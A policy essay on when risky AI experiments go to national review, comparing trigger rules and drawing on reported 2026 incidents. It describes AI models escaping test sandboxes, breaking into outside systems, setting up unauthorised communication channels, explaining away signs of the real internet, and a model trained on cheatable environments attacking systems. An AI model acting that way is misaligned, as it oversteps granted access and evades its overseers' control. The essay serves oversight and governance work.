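A larger model would make this harder to judge. Anthropic deliberately trained one of its large Opus-class models on 80 RL environments that were open to cheating. In tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Another language model was simulating all of those systems, so the attacks couldn't reach anything real. The safe list would not exempt this experiment, because the model is large. The short list might not cover it either, since the team was teaching the model to cheat, not specifically to deceive. A reviewer using the criterion would have to weigh the safe test setup against the risk that someone later steals the weights.

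In the cyber evaluation, hundreds of copies of an unreleased model attack a practice network, and the plan says the sandbox has no internet connection. The list refers the experiment because of its subject. Under the criterion, a reviewer who believes the plan may reasonably conclude that the model can't reach anyone and clear the experiment. Fictional targets add to this impression. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) warns that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

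The large RL run has the opposite problem. A frontier model practises ordinary coding tasks for weeks, with tools that let it run code. The short list doesn't mention coding, so the run goes ahead without national review. A reviewer using the criterion would notice how capable the model is, how many copies will run, and that the scoring might reward the model for getting around obstacles.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during RL runs in May and June, agents reached the internet from environments where OpenAI hadn't enabled internet access. In one run, agents probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on, and the training reinforced this behaviour.

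A regulator could add frontier RL runs with tools to the list. That would also send well-contained runs to national review, which may be acceptable if they are few. The reviewers would still need evidence from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, and that METR is to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run.

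In the automated loop, AI agents propose changes to a successor's training, test them and keep the best ones, while an engineer reads a weekly summary. This experiment matches a category on the list, but it wouldn't if the engineer approved every change without reading it. The result under the hybrid rule would then depend on the risk criterion.

The criterion is also difficult to apply to the loop, because there may be no single dangerous step. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* notes that nobody has achieved fully autonomous self-improvement. One reviewer might clear the loop for that reason, while another might refer it because faster development leaves less time to evaluate each model. Both should ask which safeguards are running. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and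 Sam Manning warn that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards internally.

All three rules would probably send the biology experiment to national review. The model might learn to identify which virus variants escape immunity, and anyone who copied its weights could then do the same. A lenient reviewer might clear the project if the model never leaves a secure research environment. If the team used public sequences instead of restricted data, as in the Evo 2 experiment, the list entry would not apply and reviewers would decide using the criterion.

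### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all acknowledged that models broke into outside systems during testing. The cases had similar subjects, but the models reached the internet in different ways.

| Company | When it happened | What staff believed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 2026 | The sandbox would contain the models | The models found unknown flaws and got out |
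| Anthropic | Four incidents, the earliest in January 2026 | The test had no internet access | A mistake had left the connection open |
| Meta | Disclosed in August 2026 | The test had no internet access | A mistake had left the connection open |
| Google | May 2026 | The test had no internet access | A mistake had left the connection open |

The Israeli security company Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests. According to CTV News, Meta blamed its model's internet access on an error by Irregular. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) gives a similar explanation for Google's incident. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributes the problem to human error and time pressure. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI also disclosed an incident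 in a test Irregular oversaw. The Hugging Face breach, however, began in OpenAI's internal evaluations.

All of these tests match the first entry on the short list, so even a four-line list would have sent them to national review. The companies' own judgements of risk were less reliable. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which it considered its highest-risk work. The monitors that read models' step-by-step reasoning were not running on the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI now estimates that the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

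National review might not have prevented the break-ins. The panel would have read the same plan as the company's staff, including the statement that the models had no internet access. It might well have approved the test unless it asked for proof.

A reviewer who is wrong about containment can underestimate the risk by a factor of 100, even with correct arithmetic. With a 10% chance at each step, the four-step chain from an escape attempt to outside damage came to 1 in 10,000. But if the connection is already open and unmonitored, the sandbox and the monitoring are certain to fail, and the chance rises to 1 in 100.

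### What reviewers could have known

For the tests with an open connection, reviewers could have found the mistake before the first run by having an engineer try to reach an outside website from the test machine. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the environment was sealed, and neither noticed the problem until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

A few trial runs would have been a much weaker check than a direct test of the connection. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models might have reached the internet and at first found break-ins in six, or about 1 in 23,500. At that average rate, 100 trial runs would have had only a 0.4% chance of including a break-in. The rate was probably higher in the faulty environments, but a direct test would still have been far more informative.

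Anthropic's first known incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. If someone had checked the network logs in January, Anthropic and Irregular might have fixed the problem before the later incidents. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told the affected companies in late July, so Google may not have known about its May incident until then.

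Google said its model had stopped before doing further damage, and the company saw no need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. A reviewer at another company would still have benefited from knowing that a supposedly sealed test had an open connection.

OpenAI's case was harder to foresee. Staff had tested and validated the sandbox, and the models escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. A reviewer who read the plan in April would have had little reason to reject the evidence from that testing and validation.

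By July, however, OpenAI had had several warnings. An internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led responders to suspicious activity by the agents, but that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its cyber evaluations before the leaders handling the outage understood what the earlier warnings meant.

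A reviewer with access to both teams would have had good reason to delay that restart. A single review before the first run would not have been enough, because the most useful evidence appeared later. Either trigger therefore needs a rule requiring another review of an experiment after an unexplained escape.

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. So a reviewer could also have known in advance that some tasks might be impossible, and asked what the models would do when they got stuck. The agents later set up an unauthorised way to communicate, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198.

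### Was containment the only mistake?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had also behaved badly. They tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't shown that the problem was this serious.

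Anthropic later recreated one of the incidents in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time, so a reviewer could not have relied on any of them to stop. But Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The false belief about containment is therefore the most useful explanation for a reviewer, because an engineer can check a network connection much more easily than a model's motives.

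Isolation isn't always possible, though. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model also took unauthorised actions there. Lahav and the institute have argued that controlled access to realistic online environments may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. Reviewers of such a test have to judge the model's behaviour and how quickly monitoring could stop it.

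In OpenAI's case, the short list would have covered the July evaluations but not the RL runs in May and June in which agents first reached the internet and became more likely to probe their surroundings. The model would already have learned some of the behaviour that made the evaluations dangerous before the list required any national review.

### An example with 10,000 experiments

The rules can also be compared by how many cases they send to national review and how many hazardous experiments they catch. All the numbers in this example are assumptions.

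Public reports don't show what share of AI experiments was hazardous. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes investigations into tens of thousands of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general calls the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These counts clearly use different definitions.

Suppose developers plan 10,000 experiments, of which 50 are hazardous. If a list flags 60% of the hazardous experiments and 1% of the others, about 130 experiments go to national review. These include 30 of the hazardous ones, and the other 20 go ahead.

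A risk criterion flags 90% of the 50 hazardous experiments and 10% of the 9,950 harmless ones, or 45 hazardous and 995 harmless experiments. If all 1,040 go to the national panel, fewer than one in twenty of the panel's cases will be hazardous.

Institutional review can reduce that number. Suppose the institution examines the 1,040 cases and refers 90% of the hazardous ones and 10% of the rest. The panel then receives about 140 cases, including 40 or 41 hazardous ones. Its workload is nearly the same as under the list, but it receives about ten more hazardous cases.

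The result depends heavily on how many hazardous cases the institution refers. If it refers only half of those it examines, the panel sees 22 or 23, fewer than under the list. It has to refer at least two-thirds to match the list. That could be difficult for a company under pressure to finish a project, even if its staff are honest. Anthropic's reviewers, for instance, sometimes dismissed correct warnings about RL environments.

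Anthropic's search for past incidents used a similar process on a much larger scale. Its first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%). Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic's earlier search had left out some transcripts with internet access, including those from the January incident, so its next stage could not have found that incident. Searching records of what a model did is also easier than judging a plan.

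### Two ways to combine the triggers

A hybrid rule can require an experiment to meet both triggers or only one. The old US dual-use policy required both. With the assumed numbers, requiring both would send only 37 cases to national review, 27 of them hazardous, if mistakes under the list and the criterion are independent. The panel would have few cases to review, but a hazardous experiment would go ahead without national review if either the list or the reviewer missed it.

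The hybrid rule used for the six experiments requires work to meet only one test, the list or the risk criterion. Listed work automatically goes to higher-level review, and the institution can't clear it. Unlisted work goes to higher-level review if it meets the risk criterion and the institution refers it. In the next table, a careful institution refers 90% of the hazardous cases it examines and a lax one refers 50%. Both refer 10% of the non-hazardous cases they examine.

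| Rule | Cases sent to national review | Hazardous experiments caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| List alone | 130 | 30 |
| Criterion, careful institution | 140 | 40 or 41 |
| Criterion, lax institution | 122 | 22 or 23 |
| Hybrid without a safe list, careful institution | 244 | 46 |
| Hybrid without a safe list, lax institution | 237 | 39 |
| Hybrid with a safe list, careful institution | 123 | 44 |
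| Hybrid with a safe list, lax institution | 116 | 37 |

The last two rows assume that the safe list exempts 6,000 experiments, two of them hazardous, before anyone applies the other triggers. The same percentages then apply to the remaining 4,000.

The automatic part of the hybrid rule limits the damage a lax institution can do. Even if the institution referred no unlisted work, the panel would still see the 30 hazardous experiments on the list (or about 29 with the safe list). But companies can still relabel their work to avoid the list, and officials still have to keep it up to date.

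The criterion covers work that nobody thought to list, such as the large RL run. But reviewers may be unfamiliar with the experiments missing from a list, so they could flag fewer of the hazardous ones than the assumed 90%. If they flagged only half of the 20 unlisted hazardous experiments, a careful institution without a safe list would catch 39 in total instead of 46.

A safe list saves the most time. The institution has to examine about 410 unlisted cases that meet the criterion, compared with about 1,000 without the list. Harmless experiments can also start immediately when they happen to match a listed description, as the small deception study does.

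Mistakes in a safe list are especially serious because nobody looks at exempt work again. If the 6,000 exempt experiments included ten hazardous ones instead of two, a careful institution would catch 37 hazardous experiments in total instead of 44. The safe list therefore needs to be worded as carefully as the list of dangerous work. For example, the exemption for small models covers only language models because otherwise a team could fine-tune a small biology model on sensitive virus data, keep it offline, set a deletion date and avoid review.

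## When should a case go to national review, and who could stop it?

Lists and risk criteria both classify an experiment based on the team's own plan, which may be wrong about containment, as in the 2026 break-ins. A case can also reach the national panel if the institution's reviewers disagree, if something unexpected happens during the work, or if auditors pick it at random.

Referring a case to national review only helps if the body that receives it can act. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a national body with a standing legal power to refuse a private company's AI experiment.

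### When the institution's reviewers disagree

Suppose a company's five-person committee reviews a plan, which goes to the national reviewer if enough members object. In the iGEM study, two of eight experts wanted to stop the project that would have spread viruses with insects, so the table uses a 25% chance that each member objects to a worrying project. It also assumes a 5% chance that each member objects to a harmless one, and that members decide independently.

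| Objections needed | Worrying projects referred | Harmless projects referred |
|---|---|---|
| One | 76% | 23% |
| Two | 37% | 2% |
| Three | 10% | 0.1% |

If one objection were enough to refer a project, the panel would see most of the worrying projects and many harmless ones. Requiring three objections would add almost nothing to the committee's own vote, because a project that alarms three of the five members has probably already failed it.

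This ground for referral needs no list or score, and it adds no work when everybody agrees. But the company chooses the committee and could fill it with people who rarely object, and those who do object may worry about their careers. Letting any member send the file to the national reviewer without the committee's consent would help. OpenAI's guidelines already call for a dissent report on each frontier RL run, which would be an obvious document to send. For now, though, the company's own leaders settle disagreements.

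### Surprises during the work

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed criteria for passing an AI incident to a higher authority. The criteria are designed for a later step, when a country decides whether an incident needs international coordination, but much of the logic also suits a company deciding whether to call in its government.

Their framework takes each incident through a series of questions. Reviewers begin by asking whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is outside the framework's scope, as military uses are. Three kinds of event then go up immediately, even if nobody has been hurt:

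- a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model's weights leave the developer's systems without permission;
- the developer loses control of a model.

The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox. For other incidents, reviewers consider whether the incident fits a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders or can be reversed, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems share. They then escalate the case, discard it or send an alert. Alerts would also be useful in national review, since a company could tell the government about a minor surprise without stopping work.

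Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that share a root cause and fall within a set period, then judge the group as a whole. Cyber evaluations at OpenAI continued despite warnings in May and June 2026. Under such a rule, the June alert could have gone to a national reviewer along with the May incident.

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two, and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The exercise exposed gaps in the criteria, but it can't show how accurate they are, because the people who designed the framework also chose the incidents and applied it.

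The EU's rules on technology failures at financial firms use several moderate thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses. A national AI reviewer could set similar thresholds for the number of outside computers a model contacted or the hours before anyone noticed. Staff can count these within a day, whereas the total damage may take months to establish.

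Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of problems that never stop completely. Suppose agents in a long RL run normally make two blocked attempts to reach the internet in every 1,000 tasks. Referring every attempt would overwhelm the reviewer. A rule could instead require the run to be paused and referred if the rate passed ten per 1,000, which might catch cases where training is reinforcing the behaviour. Every trigger depends on reliable records, and none could have caught Anthropic's January break-in while nobody knew about it.

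### Random audits

Random audits find few hazardous experiments when such experiments are rare. In the example with 10,000 experiments, the list alone cleared about 9,870, of which 20 were hazardous. An auditor who re-examined 500 of the cleared experiments at random would find about one of the 20 on average.

Audits measure how often staff clear the wrong cases and give staff a reason to be careful. To find more of the hazardous experiments, auditors would also need to choose some cases on purpose, such as those with unexplained network traffic.

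### What a national reviewer needs

A national reviewer needs people who can read training code and attack a sandbox. It also needs secure access to the model, preferably on the developer's machines, because a copy of the weights on a government server could also be stolen. Private testers can help, but Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

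The rules also need a default for when the reviewer misses the deadline. An understaffed reviewer could let dangerous work go ahead if silence counts as approval, or block harmless work if it counts as refusal. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, a bill on release reviews, gives the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and lets the developer go ahead if the government misses the deadline. That is easier to accept for a release the company has already tested than for an experiment nobody has tried. The rules could require explicit approval for experiments in the highest hazard class and let others go ahead if the deadline passes without a decision.

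A developer also needs a way to challenge a refusal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes written reasons, a specified way to get any restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different government authority. She would limit reviewers to five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, deploy to a limited group, wait a fixed time for more evidence, or accept a restriction under a named law. Her list is for releases, but it would also work for experiments if a smaller trial run replaced the limited deployment.

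Finally, someone needs the power to stop an experiment. That power should include ordering a short emergency pause that takes effect before any appeal, because a model can break into another company's computers in two days, while an appeal can take weeks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom are the obvious candidates to conduct national reviews. Both can assess models, but neither is a regulator.

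| What a reviewer needs | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Assesses frontier models, but the NSA leads the newer federal review | An internationally recognised centre of expertise |
| Access to models | Developers can refuse | Developers can refuse |
| Binding deadlines | None | None |
| Appeals | No binding decisions to appeal | No binding decisions to appeal |
| Power to halt work | None | None |

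The British entries are based on *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The MPs praise AISI's work but warn that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, news of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The ten gaps they list in British policy include weak controls on training, containment and internal use, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. Giving AISI legal powers would fix only part of this, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models.

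In June, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to De Mooy.

### Release review and the June 2026 order

The closest US practice to national review of experiments is the voluntary review of models before release under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. A group led by the NSA was to design the review framework, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing.

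The White House decided to keep the framework secret. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that it later gave a handful of technology companies an outline, and that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the document. By August, about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, and nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen them.

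The government can act much more forcefully under an older law. In June, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. Customers who had built products on those models lost access without warning. De Mooy notes that the government had published no criteria for the decision and defined no route to reinstatement.

The order shows that the US government can stop a model quickly, but it is a poor precedent for reviewing experiments. Export controls are meant for technology that goes abroad or to foreign nationals. A training run in an American data centre may involve neither, although many AI companies employ foreign researchers.

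Secret criteria have the same weakness as a secret list, because developers can't tell what they cover. Some developers may cancel safe work out of caution, and others can claim they had no notice that their work needed approval. De Mooy takes a remedy from export controls. For decades, officials published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, and kept their methods of assessment classified. A reviewer of AI experiments could likewise publish the kinds of experiment that need approval and keep the test questions secret.

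### What California requires on internal use

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, is one of the few American laws that cover the use of models inside a company. Large frontier developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office. Companies do these assessments themselves and don't need the state's permission to start an experiment.

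The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Gomez and colleagues find that most of the triggers depend on harm that has already happened. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. A developer may know that somebody has copied the weights and never learn what they did with them. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, which can be reportable before anyone is hurt, but not if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

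In November, Governor Gavin Newsom presented a plan that would extend disclosure rules to loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations also include independent checks at every stage of training, a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and caps on recursive self-improvement. The checks during training would come closest to reviewing experiments, but they remain recommendations.

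California has also gone to court, accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. If the state wins, companies will have a strong reason to take more care with risky tests. But a court that rules after a test can't replace a reviewer who reads the plan beforehand.

### The November proposal for hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short anonymous policy proposal published in November, would sort AI by hazard level, as the government does with nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test them against real incidents and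 publish them within six months.

Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, much as bank examiners do at large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models and check the safeguards while a model was being built. This arrangement would be stronger than the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, because the examiners would work for the government.

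The proposal is still an outline. It doesn't define any of the levels or specify whether an examiner could stop a training run. Its most detailed penalties concern AI for military and intelligence work, where companies that knowingly hide serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm.

The levels would also apply to models, and an experiment can be more or less dangerous than the model it starts from. Fine-tuning a low-hazard biology model on sensitive virus data, for example, might produce a high-hazard one. The scale would work better as a trigger if the reviewer used the highest level the model could plausibly reach during the experiment. This again requires a forecast, but only a rough one, since the reviewer chooses between a few levels instead of estimating a probability.

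### Could Congress make review binding?

The rules for risky biology research are enforced mostly through conditions on federal grants, which AI companies can do without. Government contracts give officials a little influence over these companies. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, but the company continued to develop frontier models.

A binding system would therefore need a law. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American courts might treat such a law, using two policies: government approval of AI models (including approval of training) and classification of AI research. They consider both workable but expect each to raise different legal problems.

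Only Congress can create the power to stop an experiment. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. An executive order can't supply that permission, so a president who tried to require licenses for training runs without it would probably lose in court.

Free speech is the next obstacle, because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government measures that stop speech in advance. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption software. A district court agreed that software could be speech. The appeals court didn't extend this to object code, the version a machine runs, and the case never reached the Supreme Court.

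Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if courts protected model development, they would probably accept a licensing system with fair procedures. An order that stops a researcher from publishing would be far harder to justify, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

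A reviewer's ban on a training run is therefore easier to defend legally than a ban on a paper about it. This matters when an experiment's main danger is what others could learn from the results. If a team has found a cheap way to train a hacking model, a national reviewer could probably control the next run more easily than the publication of the method. No court has settled this, and a company could argue that running code is how its researchers express and test ideas.

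Vagueness is a particular problem for risk criteria. A court can strike down a law if people can't tell what it forbids, and Mark and Scher expect specific wording to decide whether AI rules survive. "Do not train on data from this register without approval" is clear enough to punish someone for breaking, but "Do not run experiments that could seriously harm society" is much less clear. One solution is to penalise companies for breaking clear duties, such as describing the experiment honestly and waiting for an answer, and leave the risk itself to the reviewer's judgement. A company that made an honest mistake about risk would have to stop or change the work, but wouldn't be fined for it.

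The best precedent for controlling research is the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government classify sensitive nuclear research even when it is done outside government. Scientists had begun to keep such work secret before the law existed. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

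The precedent supports the idea that Congress can restrict dangerous knowledge, but it gives less reason to think the restriction would work for AI. Mark and Scher point out that there are no widely publicised cases of a non-state group with a nuclear weapon, but they acknowledge that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly. A bomb also needs rare material and huge industrial plants, whereas developers have worked out some useful AI training methods on a handful of chips.

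### What the bills would let officials stop

Several proposals before Congress would give officials new powers, but most of those powers start after the experiments are over.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, the incident that best makes the case for such a power, because the breach began in a structured test of models that included an unreleased one.

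Anthropic's draft bill, which relies on the Commerce Department and a federal judge, would bar every other department or agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to CNA. That would protect a company from another surprise like the June order. But officials who discovered a dangerous training run would have to persuade a judge that the harm was imminent, which is hard to do for a model that hasn't finished training.

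The FRONTIER Act is broader in one respect, because the U.S. House of Representatives text defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. Licensed private verifiers would assess whether a large developer's safety policies were adequate, rather than review each experiment. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill in November to add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

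On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation that goes further than his company's draft. His outline would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and might impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also reports that the government could block models it considered unsafe. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, by contrast, emphasises public bodies that evaluate models before deployment.

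Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes a law more likely. But Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and about 259 in the House, so they would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

### Thousands of experiments a week

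The most practical objection to national review is that AI research moves too fast for it. If a company's agents start 2,000 experiments a week and a proper review of each takes ten hours, the reviewer would need 500 full-time staff for that company alone. Delaying each experiment by 90 days, the time allowed for a biology review, would end automated research.

Reviewers can avoid this by approving a whole class of work within set limits. Aviation has a version of this. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design once, then lets the manufacturer build copies under a production certificate. An approval for automated coding experiments might set these limits:

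- every run starts from a named version of the model;
- the sandbox has no outside connection, and software checks this before each run;
- no run uses more than 100 copies or lasts longer than a day;
- the training tasks come from an approved set;
- the run stops and staff report it if a model tries to leave the sandbox.

If 98% of the 2,000 experiments stay within the limits, the company's committee would review the other 40. It might clear 36 and refer four to the national reviewer, which would take 40 hours in total, or one person's working week, to review them. Software must be able to enforce the limits, and the agents doing the research must not be able to change that software.

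Small experiments can together produce a large improvement. If each of 100 successful experiments makes a model 1% better at some task and the gains compound, the final model is about 2.7 times as good as the original, even though no single experiment looked important. A class approval should therefore expire after a fixed time or when the model reaches a set score on a test, whichever comes first. A company would also need fresh approval to move the work to a stronger model.

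This reply works best for repetitive experiments. It does little for a research team that changes its methods every week, because each change may take the work outside the limits. That team would have to wait more often or accept a tighter sandbox in exchange for broader permission.

The government's slowness is harder to fix. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, so limits written into regulations could be out of date by the time they take effect. Congress could put the power to review into law and let the agency change the technical limits quickly, with a right to challenge them afterwards. But faster changes give companies less notice, which makes the vagueness problem worse.

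### Secrecy, capture and work moving abroad

Companies have a legitimate reason to fear national review, because a reviewer would hold detailed plans for their most valuable experiments. Some of those plans would also help an attacker. A reviewer can reduce the danger by reading sensitive files on the company's premises and keeping only the decision and its reasons. The public needs to know how many cases the reviewer saw, how long they took and how many it refused, but doesn't need the plans. De Mooy proposes yearly figures of this kind for releases.

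Industry could also capture the reviewer, so that it serves the companies it oversees. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told the Senate in September that the government, not AI companies, must set binding safety standards. Government review would still carry the risk of capture. An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending companies, and examiners who spend years at one company may start to think like its staff. A legal right of access would solve the first problem. Rotating examiners between companies and limiting their later jobs in the industry would help with the second.

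Politicians can capture a reviewer too. The administration that shut down Anthropic's models in June had banned the company from the Pentagon four months earlier. The two decisions may be unrelated, but outsiders can't check because there are no published criteria. Companies that dislike regulation have good reason to want written rules and a right of appeal.

The last objection is that strict review would push experiments to other countries. Amodei himself opposes a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. The largest training runs are the hardest to move, since they need huge data centres and people who know how to use them. A law can also cover a company's experiments wherever it rents the chips. In November, the US Commerce Department acted against a similar loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

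Small experiments are much easier to move abroad, because a researcher who needs eight chips to test a new training method can find them in almost any country. National review would do little to stop that. But moving abroad doesn't always avoid review, since China already requires expert re-review of some AI projects. British MPs want an international convention on AI safety in 2027, when the United Kingdom holds the G20 presidency. If governments agreed on even a short list of experiments that need review, companies would gain less by moving the most dangerous ones.
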